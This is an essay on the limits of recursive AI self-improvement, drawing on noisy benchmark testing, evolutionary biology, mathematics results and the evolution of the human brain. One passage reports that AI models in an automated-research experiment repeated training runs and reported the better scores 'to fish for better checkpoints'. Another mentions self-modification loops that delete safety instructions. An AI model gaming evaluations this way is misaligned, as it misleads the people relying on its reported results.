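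Another remedy is to check the output. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) notes earlier work in which a correction step stabilised the loop. A developer can run generated code and discard whatever fails, or pass generated proofs through a proof checker. These checks add information that the model did not supply. But removing wrong answers does not restore missing ones, so rare methods can still disappear unless developers also preserve variety.

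### How many questions does a one-point gain take?

Testing is harder to make exact than copying. Suppose two AI systems each pass about 70 per cent of 500 independent questions. If their results are also independent of each other, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is:

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.029, or 2.9 points

A one-point improvement is therefore well within the noise. A developer would need 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.005² = 16,800 questions to reduce the standard error to half a point, so that one point equals two standard errors.

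Giving both systems the same questions greatly reduces the number needed, because only the questions on which they disagree affect the measured difference. If they disagree on only 10 per cent of the questions, the 0.42 in the numerator (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) falls to about 0.10, and 4,000 questions are enough. The reduction is largest for small edits, since a slightly changed agent tends to pass and fail the same questions as its parent.

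The differences reported between self-modifying agents can be smaller than the noise in the test. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent beat the Darwin Gödel Machine's by two tasks out of 60, or about three percentage points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about nine points.

Searching through many versions makes the problem worse. If 100 equally good agents each answer 500 questions and get 70 per cent right on average, the best score among them will typically be about 75 per cent. A developer who keeps the top scorer will record a gain of about five points, even though that agent is no better than the others.

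When a gain is too small for the test to detect, chance largely decides whether it survives, much as it does for mutations below the drift barrier, whose effects are too small for selection to act on. Doubling a population halves the smallest advantage that selection can act on, because a mutation is exposed to selection again in every generation as it spreads. But a developer who makes one decision per edit has to quadruple the number of test questions to detect a gain half as large.

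### Noise in self-improvement loops

So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, borrow the terms "drift" and "selection" from population genetics to describe agents that edit their own instructions. For a true gain g, tested on n tasks, they calculate:

z = g√n / D

D is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions' results on a single task. When z is near zero, the system is in the drift regime and noise decides. When z is large, selection decides. The table applies their formula to edits tested on 500 shared questions, where the old and new versions disagree on 10 per cent. It shows how often each rule would keep an edit:

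| True effect of the edit | Keep it if it scores higher | Keep it only if the gain is statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| One-point gain | 76% | 17% |
| No effect | 50% | 5% |
| One-point loss | 24% | 1% |

Under the first rule, the agent gets worse on average if one-point losses are more than about three times as common as one-point gains. The stricter rule raises that threshold to about 19 times, but it discards most real improvements.

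The same trade-off appeared in experiments by So and colleagues. In 27 loops, they repeatedly proposed deleting one of several overlapping safety instructions, which made almost no difference to the score. The rule that kept any change with a higher score accepted 48 per cent of the deletions, and a paired significance test accepted 4 per cent. But on batches of 40 tasks, the test accepted a real 7.5-point gain only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the looser rule.

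Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, argue that noise of this kind is the main reason such loops stall. They ran seven methods for improving the text or code around a fixed model, 1,030 times in total. Good edits existed on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, since choosing the best of 100 for each task would have raised success by about three points more than luck could explain. But a selection rule that compared two edits using a single attempt at each task picked the better one only 49.7 per cent of the time. AI judges that read the records of the attempts did no better.

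Comparing whole methods takes even more testing, because two runs of the same method produce different agents. Zeng and colleagues surveyed 171 published results in which a new method beat its strongest competitor, and found a median lead of 3.4 points. Reliably detecting a lead of that size would take about 5 full runs per method on the least noisy of four benchmarks and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Only 6 of the 171 results were averages over more than one run.

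Noise does not stop every loop. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) found that in runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The true effects of edits varied by about 6.4 points, roughly twice the estimated noise of 3.3 points. This was enough variation for selection to favor helpful edits, and simulations in which edits had no effect on average could still account for the rising scores. As agents improve and the available gains get smaller, the same test will become worse at distinguishing those gains from noise.

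Developers can lower this barrier by repeating promising tests, using more questions for close decisions, or testing several edits together so that their combined gain is easier to distinguish from noise, although a harmful edit may then go unnoticed among the good ones. *RRSI* (2026) measures the noise first and rejects any version that scores further below the best so far than the noise would explain. Comparing with the best score each time prevents many small losses from adding up unnoticed. More testing takes little time and compute for short questions, but much more for tasks that take an agent hours, and more still for changes to training, where each trial may require a new model. It also doesn't fix a test that consistently rewards the wrong behaviour.

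### Is there a threshold for self-improvement?

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complex as itself. He thought that machines below a critical size could build only simpler ones, while machines above it could build ones that were equally or more complex. His self-reproducing machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of all three. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint and the constructor build a new machine from one copy, then attaches the other copy to the new machine. Since the copier doesn't need to interpret the blueprint, it can also pass on changes to it, and evolution can act on those changes.

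Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a similar threshold for AI in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They define introspection as a system's ability to simulate its own operation, and conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this ability. Using a 1930s theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, they show that a program can obtain its own code, simulate it for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and output a modified version. They also prove that a finite, self-contained program able to rewrite every part of itself on purpose must contain a description of itself.

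These theorems concern what a program can change, not whether it gets better. One step in the proof uses a program that accepts every change and eventually works through all possible contents of one section of its code, with no tendency to improve. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang recognise that their result does not guarantee rising performance, and that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. A system past the threshold would still need tests, and those tests would still be noisy.

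The requirement that the program be self-contained also excludes most AI development. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine read their own code from files, and outside software runs and tests each new version. AI companies likewise store their models' weights and training code, so people or other programs can modify a model that carries no description of itself. Bacteria meet von Neumann's condition, since they copy their DNA and use it to build the cell. But they do not simulate themselves, and Lenski's populations have kept improving for decades because the environment does the testing.

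The paper's evidence is that today's self-improvement loops level off and that language models have only partial knowledge of their own workings. Both observations are accurate, but noisy tests, faulty tests and ordinary diminishing returns also produce plateaus. To test the proposal, researchers would have to give otherwise identical systems self-models that differ in accuracy and compare how long the systems keep improving. That requires a measure of introspection, which the proposal does not yet have. The paper also leaves open whether any threshold would be sharp or gradual.

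## Which limits does deliberate design remove?

Noisy tests hamper a clever designer nearly as much as they hamper blind search. Fitness valleys hamper a designer less, because a designer can change several things before testing the result, whereas in evolution every intermediate step has to survive on its own.

### Two changes that help only together

Suppose two mutations together would improve a bacterium, but either one alone lowers its fitness by 1 per cent. The population has 10⁸ cells, and each mutation occurs once in 10⁹ cell copyings. New carriers of the first mutation appear at a rate of 0.1 per generation, and selection removes about 1 per cent of them in each generation, so the average number alive at any time is:

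10⁸ × 10⁻⁹ / 0.01 = 10

Each of these ten cells has a 10⁻⁹ chance per generation of acquiring the second mutation. The population therefore produces about 10⁻⁸ double mutants per generation, so one should appear about every 10⁸ generations. If the mutations can occur in either order, the wait halves to 50 million generations, or about 21,000 years at the rate cells divide in Lenski's flasks. Most new double mutants would also die out by chance before spreading.

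If each mutation instead raised fitness by 1 per cent on its own, both would spread through the population within several thousand generations. But if the improvement needed three mutations, and every incomplete combination lowered fitness by 1 per cent, the wait would be more than three million times as long as when it needed two.

Large populations can cross fitness valleys. The wait for the double mutant is inversely proportional to population size, so 10¹² bacteria would need only about 5,000 generations to produce it.

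A programmer can make both changes at once, but this helps only if the programmer knows which two to make. With 1,000 possible edits, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so trying combinations blindly soon becomes impractical for a designer too.

### Proposals made for a reason

Mutations occur whether or not they would help the organism. A language model that edits an agent can read the record of a failed task and propose a change to address the failure. This removes much of the wait for a useful change and avoids many of the harmful ones that random mutation produces. The edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine broke nearly as many tasks as they fixed, which is a poor record for a programmer, but random changes to the same code would usually have stopped it from running.

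Directed variation has its own biases, because a proposer can only suggest what it can think of. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an experiment in automated research by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas. The changes that worked included adjusting the training algorithm's constants and even changing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Adjusting a constant can be a reasoned proposal, but any gain from a new seed is due to chance.

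### Following a gradient

Training directs changes to a neural network more exactly, because each step uses the gradient to move every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The backpropagation algorithm calculates the gradient for all the weights together, with only a few times the computation needed to run the network once.

In a network with d weights, a random step typically changes the error by about 1/√d as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, and half of the time it makes the error worse. With a billion weights, that fraction is about 1/32,000. A random change becomes less likely to point in a useful direction as a system gains parts, which severely limits blind search. Gradients remove this limit.

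Gradient descent uses only the slope at the network's current position, so it has no more foresight than natural selection. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, compare such training to movement on a fitness landscape. They explain that networks need far more weights than the task strictly requires because the extra weights offer ways out of poor solutions. A large network can therefore often go around a valley that would block a small one.

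Trade-offs also remain, because the gradient averages over all the training examples, and where these conflict, training produces a compromise. Many design decisions have no gradient. For example, developers cannot differentiate the error with respect to whether an agent has a search tool, so they or their AI systems have to test the agent with one.

### Inheriting what was learned

A bird that learns to open milk bottles does not pass the skill on in its DNA, so its chicks have to learn it themselves. Human culture preserves much more of what people learn, but each child still spends years acquiring it. Copying an AI model's weights passes on everything the model has learned, immediately and to any number of copies.

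However, the weights work only in the design they were trained for. A model with a substantially different design usually needs new training, either on the original data or on its predecessor's output. Adding knowledge to an existing model can also cause catastrophic forgetting, which Erden and Faltings attribute to the training objective. When a network trains on a new task alone, its error measure doesn't include performance on the old one. The same network can learn both tasks if it trains on them together.

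Mixing old examples into the new training prevents much of the loss, but the amount of training grows quickly. Suppose each update adds one unit of material and the developer trains on everything collected so far. Ten updates then take 55 units of training instead of 10, and a hundred take 5,050 instead of 100. Reinforcement learning preserves old abilities much better than training on worked examples does, so Erden and Faltings go too far when they conclude that current methods cannot effectively integrate new knowledge without destroying old knowledge. Still, retraining a model risks losing old abilities or takes extra training to keep them, which copying a model does not.

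### Copying parts between lineages

Bats cannot get feathers from birds, even if they would have some use for them, because animals inherit nearly all their genes from parents of their own species. Bacteria take up genes from other species, but mostly a few at a time. A programmer can copy a search tool from one AI agent into an unrelated one. A lineage of agents therefore no longer has to invent everything it uses, and two improvements found separately no longer have to compete.

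A copied part still has to fit the system that receives it. A function written for one date format fails when it receives another, but a programmer can usually read the code and write a converter. Neural networks are harder to adapt in this way. Suppose one network uses its first neuron to detect edges and its second to detect colour, while another network does the reverse. Replacing the first network's edge detector with the neuron in the same position in the other network leaves it with two colour detectors and no edge detector. Real networks spread what they have learned across thousands of neurons, and Erden and Faltings argue that this prevents engineers from taking them apart and reusing the pieces as they would with other machines.

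Developers can avoid this limit by training one model on another's answers, which transfers behaviour instead of parts. They have to pay for the training, and the new model may not learn behaviour that the chosen questions did not cover.

### Starting afresh

In a giraffe, the nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and runs back up, a detour of several metres. The same route was short in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors, and as necks grew longer, lengthening the nerve slightly was always an easier change than rerouting it. Every ancestor of a living giraffe had to survive and reproduce, so there was never a chance to take the animal out of use and redesign it.

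An engineer can discard a design and start over, so earlier choices don't constrain the new design unless others rely on the old one. Old software is often hard to replace because other programs rely on how it behaves, including its mistakes. A new version that corrects the mistakes may break those programs.

Starting again can also recreate the valley, because a company may have to fund a new design while it is still worse than the old one. Suppose a new kind of model would eventually be much better than the current one, but its first version is 20 per cent worse and it needs three expensive training runs to catch up. A company that funds only designs that beat its current best will abandon it after the first run. A company that expects the later improvement can pay for all three runs, though its forecast may be wrong.

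### How well directed are AI proposals?

Mathematics provides striking evidence of directed search by AI. The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. If such a map has a constant, non-zero Jacobian (a measure of how the map stretches space around each point), it never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture says that it never sends two distant points to the same place either. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, a map that sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample.

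The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, judged this map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". He explained that the map has degree seven, so its Jacobian could have as many as 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which have to cancel, while the three polynomials that make up the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

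A better description of the problem makes the search far smaller. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear expression while the other two form the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, and a counterexample needs this kind of collision. If the two expressions have no root in common and the scale is chosen suitably, neighbouring pairs do not collide. The remaining task is to cut the problem down to three dimensions so that the set of allowed pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Apart from symmetries, there are only three kinds of cut to consider, and one of them works.

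Mathematicians found this explanation afterwards, so it does not show how Fable arrived at the map. Tao also had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why that particular cut works. But the example shows how much a designer can gain by changing the description of a problem, which natural selection cannot do on purpose. Lenat likewise changed Eurisko's language to make useful changes easier to reach.

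Failed proposals waste little computation in this case because a short calculation exposes them. Testing a training method takes much more. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on graphics chips and asked them to invent a method for improving an already trained language model. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent technique developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

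OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15 per cent after Epoch allowed for the slower training and excluded improvements outside the task's rules, and even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Repeating runs this way raises the best score by chance, as taking more random draws does, without improving the method.

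An AI lineage can inherit a written idea perfectly and still lack the skill to make it work. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, scored highest by rebuilding part of the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to use SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the published result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper in a separate test.

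The comparison is hard for the models because Epoch chose a human method that had already succeeded. Many human teams would also fail to match it with the same resources. The experiment covers only one technique and has no random proposals for comparison, so it does not measure how much better the models were than blind search. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Their result still fits *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which reports that agents make progress on research tasks whose success is easy to verify but have more trouble with open-ended ones.

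### Landscapes on which every search is slow

Some searches take too long even when an intelligent designer proposes the candidates and tests them exactly. In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), Artem Kaznatcheev showed that on certain fitness landscapes, evolution cannot reach even a local peak in a feasible time. Biologists had usually assumed that populations reach local peaks fairly quickly and get stuck there.

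To see how a climb can take so long, consider three genes with two versions each, 0 and 1, and suppose that fitness rises at every step along this path:

000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

The peak, 100, is one mutation away from the start, but a lineage that follows the path takes seven steps to reach it. Each additional gene roughly doubles the length of such a path, so with 60 genes it has about 10¹⁸ steps. In this small example, a lucky mutation could take the shortcut. But Kaznatcheev constructed landscapes on which populations that adopt one beneficial mutation at a time keep missing the shortcuts, even though there is only one peak and always a short uphill route to it. A designer who understood such a landscape could take the short route, so the delay comes from evolution's lack of foresight.

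His more general result also applies to designers. On landscapes where each gene's contribution to fitness depends on at least two other genes, no efficient procedure of any kind can always find a local peak. The proof assumes that some local search problems have no fast algorithm (FP ≠ PLS), which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The result concerns the hardest landscapes of this type as the number of genes grows, and does not show how common they are in nature or engineering.

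The result also concerns reaching an exact peak, and designers usually settle for less. On Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes, the benefit of the next mutation can shrink slowly, as a power law, so a population may keep improving for as long as anyone observes it, much as Lenski's bacteria have. Engineers can also choose which landscape they search. If they build a system from 60 parts that do not interact, with two versions of each, improving one part at a time reaches the best design in at most 60 steps. Real parts do interact, but modular design still makes the search easier.

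### A proved limit on matrix multiplication

Mathematicians can sometimes prove exactly where improvement must stop. Neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) defines the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, as the lowest power of n that any method can achieve or come arbitrarily close to. The product has n² entries, so ω cannot be below 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

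| Method or bound | Exponent | Extra work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best before September 2026 | 2.371 | 5.17 times |
| Proved limit, November 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ω is at most 9/4. The previous bound, 2.371, could easily have looked like the limit after decades of ever smaller gains, but OpenAI's models took a different approach, based on multiplying polynomials. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) turned the proof into an explicit algorithm. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that the ingredients of this approach could not give a better bound than 9/4, but left open whether another approach could.

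On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no algorithm can multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. The value of the exponent was formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If a faster algorithm existed, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds of shrinking would take these networks below the minimum size set by a separate proof. The result covers every possible algorithm, so greater intelligence would not help an AI system find one with a lower exponent.

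This limit has very little effect on practical hardware. The November proof also shows that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, while the usual method takes a trillion multiplications, 2,000 times as many. At such sizes, constant factors and the time spent moving numbers between memory and processor matter more than the exponent. AlphaEvolve's faster routine for training Gemini was a practical improvement of this kind, and the new proof doesn't rule out others like it.

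The proof also covers only exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. Developers can round the numbers more coarsely, skip entries that are zero, or design a model that needs fewer multiplications.

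## What does the evolution of the human brain show?

Researchers have proved a limit for matrix multiplication but not for intelligence in general, so people on both sides of the dispute over an intelligence explosion look for evidence in the evolution of the human brain. Some think it shows that humans are already near the best possible balance of mental abilities. Others point out that a few million years of undirected evolution turned an ape into a species that does science, and infer that large gains were easy to find and that more remain.

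### The case for a limit near the human level

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could, but it is much worse than people at other kinds of thinking. Kelly also cites the engineering rule that improving one ability weakens another, so a general-purpose mind will do each task less well than a specialist. He argues that intelligence must have a limit because every physical quantity has one, and he asks why humans can't already be at that limit.

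The fact that intelligence has many dimensions does not by itself imply a limit. Two minds may be impossible to rank if each is better at something, but one may still be better in every respect, just as a new laptop can beat an old one in speed, memory, weight and battery life. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects a single scale, but predicts that AI will be superhuman in some domains and worse than people in others. Current models fit this description, since they are much better at mathematics than at interpreting pictures.

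A limit can also be far away. Speed has a limit, but the fastest sprinters run at about a 25-millionth of the speed of light. As *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* points out, Kelly gives no evidence that humans are close to the maximum, and argues only that nobody has shown otherwise. He also wrote in 2017 that the resources spent on AI were growing exponentially but its abilities were not. METR has since found exponential growth in the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, which contradicts his claim on at least one measure.

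The neuroscientist Erik Hoel extended Kelly's argument with a comparison from biology. An organism that was the fittest in every environment would have to withstand more heat than deep-sea vent bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. No such organism exists, because adapting to one environment usually makes an organism less fit in another, and Hoel thinks the same is true of minds. This is a good reason to doubt that any system could be the best at everything, but a system can surpass people without meeting that standard. A general AI system might always lose to a specialised chess program and still beat every human player.

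Hoel later acknowledged that single AI systems had learned to do many different tasks well. He now expects AI roughly as general as a human within his lifetime, though he still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hoel's argument borrows its name from a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose there is a finite set of designs, and a function f gives each design one of a finite set of scores. A search method, a, uses the scores so far to choose which design to test next, and never tests the same design twice. After m tests it has a list of scores, d. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, and for every m and d:

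Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Both sums run over every possible f. So if every f is equally likely, all methods have the same chance of obtaining any given list of scores, and none does better on average than any other.

For example, if three designs can each pass or fail, there are eight possible functions. A method that tests two of the designs will find a passing one for six of the eight functions, whichever design it tests first and however it chooses the second.

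The theorem holds because most possible functions have no pattern, so past tests give no information about untested designs. In a world like that, a bridge that had carried a thousand lorries would be no more likely to carry the next one than a paper bridge. Real problems usually have some structure, and a method that uses it can do far better than chance.

Suppose the scores of 100 designs in a row rise to a single peak and then fall, with no ties. A method can test designs 50 and 51, keep the half containing the higher-scoring one, and repeat. This finds the peak in at most 14 tests, whereas testing in a random order takes about 50 on average. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to rank 100 designs, and only about 6 × 10²⁹ of them have a single peak. The halving method's advantage on these rankings is offset by worse performance on some of the others, but that does not matter to an engineer whose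 problems all have a single peak.

The theorem therefore does not show how close humans are to a limit. Averaged over all possible problems, people do no better than lizards, but they are much better at science. Hoel recognised that the theorem's assumptions limit its use and relied on the looser principle that adapting a mind to some problems tends to make it worse at others. Whether that principle keeps AI near the human level depends on what the trade-offs are and what causes them.

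### What a larger brain costs an animal

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses roughly 20 per cent of its energy. In a person who burns 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest, the brain uses about 300. A brain twice as large, running at the same rate, would need another 300 a day, which could be fatal in a famine. Nearly all of this energy also turns into heat, which the blood has to carry away.

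Birth also constrains brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through the mother's pelvis, which also has to work for walking upright. Yudkowsky accepts that this adequately explains why nobody has a head three times the normal size. But he doubts that human heads are at the limit, since many people have larger than average heads and their mothers survived. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than modern humans. He infers that selection has not strongly favoured larger brains in recent human evolution, either because a larger brain added little intelligence or because the added intelligence did little to increase the number of surviving children.

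Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. At five metres per second, a signal crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 30 milliseconds. A brain with eight times the volume would be twice as long, so the signal would take 60 milliseconds. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster but take up more space, which makes the brain larger still.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they are noisier. Neurons signal by letting charged atoms through tiny channels in their membranes, and these channels sometimes open by chance. One chance opening makes little difference in a thick fibre but can set off a false signal in a very thin one. According to *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, neurons in the human cortex are already close to the size at which these false signals become a serious problem.

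### Why evolution might have left improvements unmade

These costs may explain why human brains are no larger, but they don't establish whether much better minds are possible. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg devised a test for proposed improvements to the human body. Anyone who proposes one should explain why humans have not already evolved it. According to *Evolution heuristic*, if there is no explanation, the presumption is against the change, because an attempt to improve a complex evolved system is likely to backfire.

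There are three kinds of good answer. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* calls two of them "changed tradeoffs" and "value discordance". Trade-offs have changed if, for example, a larger brain would have starved its owner on the savannah but someone who lives near a supermarket could easily feed it. Values are discordant when evolution selects for something other than what people want. John von Neumann was among the most brilliant scientists of the twentieth century, but he had only one child, so his abilities counted for little in natural selection.

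The third answer is that evolution had no way to make the improvement. Wheels are very efficient, but freely rotating ones have hardly ever evolved, because a partly formed wheel is usually useless. One exception is part of a molecular machine that cells use to make their fuel.

All three answers help explain why no animal much cleverer than a human has evolved, so the absence of one is weak evidence of a limit on intelligence. But Bostrom and Sandberg's test can only remove a reason for doubt; it does not show that engineers can build the improvement, and AI has trade-offs of its own.

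Some of those limits have the same causes as the brain's. Data centres need electricity and cooling, and signals take time to travel between chips. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data between memory and processors, or between machines, can take up most of the running time. But this constraint sets in at much higher speeds than in the brain. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so a one-second thought can contain at most about a hundred steps in sequence. An ordinary processor from 2013 could perform about a billion in the same time. AI systems also do not have to find their own food, and their size is not limited by a birth canal.

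Human abilities also provide some evidence against strong trade-offs in thinking itself. People's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, as they are across AI models. If being good at one kind of thinking made people worse at others, the scores should be negatively correlated. Some savants, who have exceptional abilities in one area, also have no obvious weakness elsewhere. But this evidence has the same flaw as the comparison between AI models. Healthier or better-nourished brains may do better at everything, which would hide a trade-off within each brain.

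### Yudkowsky's argument from human ancestors

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from Kelly's. He argues that hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct upright relatives, show no sign of steeply diminishing returns to intelligence. The argument has four main premises:

1. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, largely because their brains work better.
2. Later improvements in hominid brains did not take much longer to evolve than earlier ones.
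3. Natural selection did not become a better method of search during that time.
4. Engineers, who have foresight, should find further improvements at least as easily as natural selection would.

Together these premises imply that roughly steady effort produced steady gains. If AI systems used each gain to increase the effort, progress would accelerate. In the growth model, the history of hominids would suggest that β, which measures how fast improvements get harder, is fairly low.

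Yudkowsky supports the second premise with fossil evidence. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. Brain size rose at a steady or increasing rate. Nobody can measure how much cleverer each species was than the last, so these dates show only that there was no obvious slowdown.

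The brain's energy use provides a less direct argument. Suppose a mutation allows the brain to do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were hardly worth having, the brain should shrink to save energy. Instead, hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better neural "software" must therefore have made a larger brain worthwhile.

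The increase was also only fourfold, which counts against the idea that each step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested something like this to Kelly, writing that each additional level of a mind takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Human intelligence rose without that much extra hardware, probably because the brain became better organised. Among living people, brain size and intelligence test scores correlate at about 0.3, so brain size accounts for at most about 9 per cent of the variance in scores.

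Yudkowsky also uses population genetics to argue that the benefits of new mutations cannot have shrunk much. A mutation with a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N) / s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000:

| Advantage of the mutation | Chance of spreading | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 6 per cent | 875 |
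| 0.3 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 8,750 |

At 25 years per generation, about 72,000 generations have passed since *Homo erectus* appeared. That is enough for about 80 of the more beneficial mutations to spread one after another, but only eight of the less beneficial ones. Several mutations can spread at once, but a mutation that helps only in combination with an earlier one cannot spread until the earlier one is common. So if the benefits of new mutations had fallen sharply, complex new brain functions would have had little time to evolve.

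This calculation concerns gains in fitness, which may not match gains in intelligence. If people strongly preferred the cleverest available partner, someone only slightly cleverer than average could have had many more children. Each gain in intelligence could then have been smaller than the last while still spreading quickly. Yudkowsky recognises this exception but thinks one would have to strain the evidence to infer steeply diminishing returns from it.

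He also argues that if intelligence had become much harder to improve, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none is far ahead of the rest. But humans did have close rivals in the Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, possibly in part because of modern humans. The present gap between humans and other animals may therefore reflect the loss of these rivals rather than rapid improvement in human intelligence.

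### Why the record may mislead

People can study the evolution of intelligence only on a planet where it happened, which could make a very unlikely process look easy. Suppose many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred. The few who open all five in time will have spent about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones, so it is almost impossible to tell from their times which locks were harder.

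Very unlikely steps in the evolution of intelligence should therefore be spaced roughly evenly through Earth's history, however unlikely each one is. The step from apes to humans took only a few million of about four billion years, so Yudkowsky considers it too short to be one of them. The origin of life or of complex cells could easily be one. So selective observation weakens conclusions about the whole route from cells to humans much more than conclusions about the step from apes to humans.

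The fourth premise, about engineers, is harder to defend. Yudkowsky expects that engineers who could build a mind equal to *Homo erectus* would soon be able to build a human one, because the two brains have so much in common. But AI developers have not followed the path that hominids took. AI models can prove difficult theorems and still miscount objects in a picture. Yudkowsky accepts that AI could reach a level of performance by a different route, as chess programs did. The difficulties may come in a different order there, so the ease of the last step in human evolution is weak evidence that the next step in AI will be easy.

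All the evidence also comes from one lineage. Biologists can compare Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria to see which results were due to chance, but nobody can rerun human evolution.

### Did natural selection change its target?

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that AI progress will probably be gradual, partly because people will build slightly worse versions of a powerful system first. The leap in abilities from apes to humans looks like a counterexample. He argues that chimpanzees' survival depends little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so natural selection had mostly neglected these abilities in apes, and simple changes could have improved them a great deal. Progress was fast once hominids began to live in ways that rewarded them. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures" argument.

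AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should find the easy improvements as they go rather than leave many for later.

This undermines Yudkowsky's second premise more than his third. Natural selection may have searched in the same way throughout, but if it began to favor intelligence strongly only in the last few million years, the record covers just the start of that search. Lenski's bacteria also improved fastest soon after they entered a new environment, and the slowdown became clear only over thousands of generations. Hominid brains could likewise have been improving quickly because they were at an early stage, before a similar slowdown.

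Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains almost certainly increased, and thinks this could explain why brain growth seems to have accelerated. If so, he thinks steady returns to each unit of selection would be enough to fit the record, and his argument does not need increasing returns. He also stresses that human abilities extend far beyond what evolution selected for. Brains that evolved to make bows and outwit rivals can also program computers. If abilities carry over this widely, a system that developers improve for one purpose may suddenly become useful for many others.

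Christiano's explanation could also apply to AI if the tasks that customers pay for overlap only partly with AI research. Developers may then leave easy improvements in research ability undiscovered, and progress could jump when they start to train for that ability directly. His argument therefore supports gradual progress in what developers already measure and reward, but not necessarily in everything else.

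### Culture as a second inheritance system

The achievements attributed to the human brain in the first premise depended on many brains. A person who grew up alone could not invent algebra, let alone land on the Moon. Humans inherit genes from their parents, and language, tools and knowledge from their society. This second inheritance can change many times within a lifetime. It may explain much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, who learn some skills from one another but accumulate far less knowledge.

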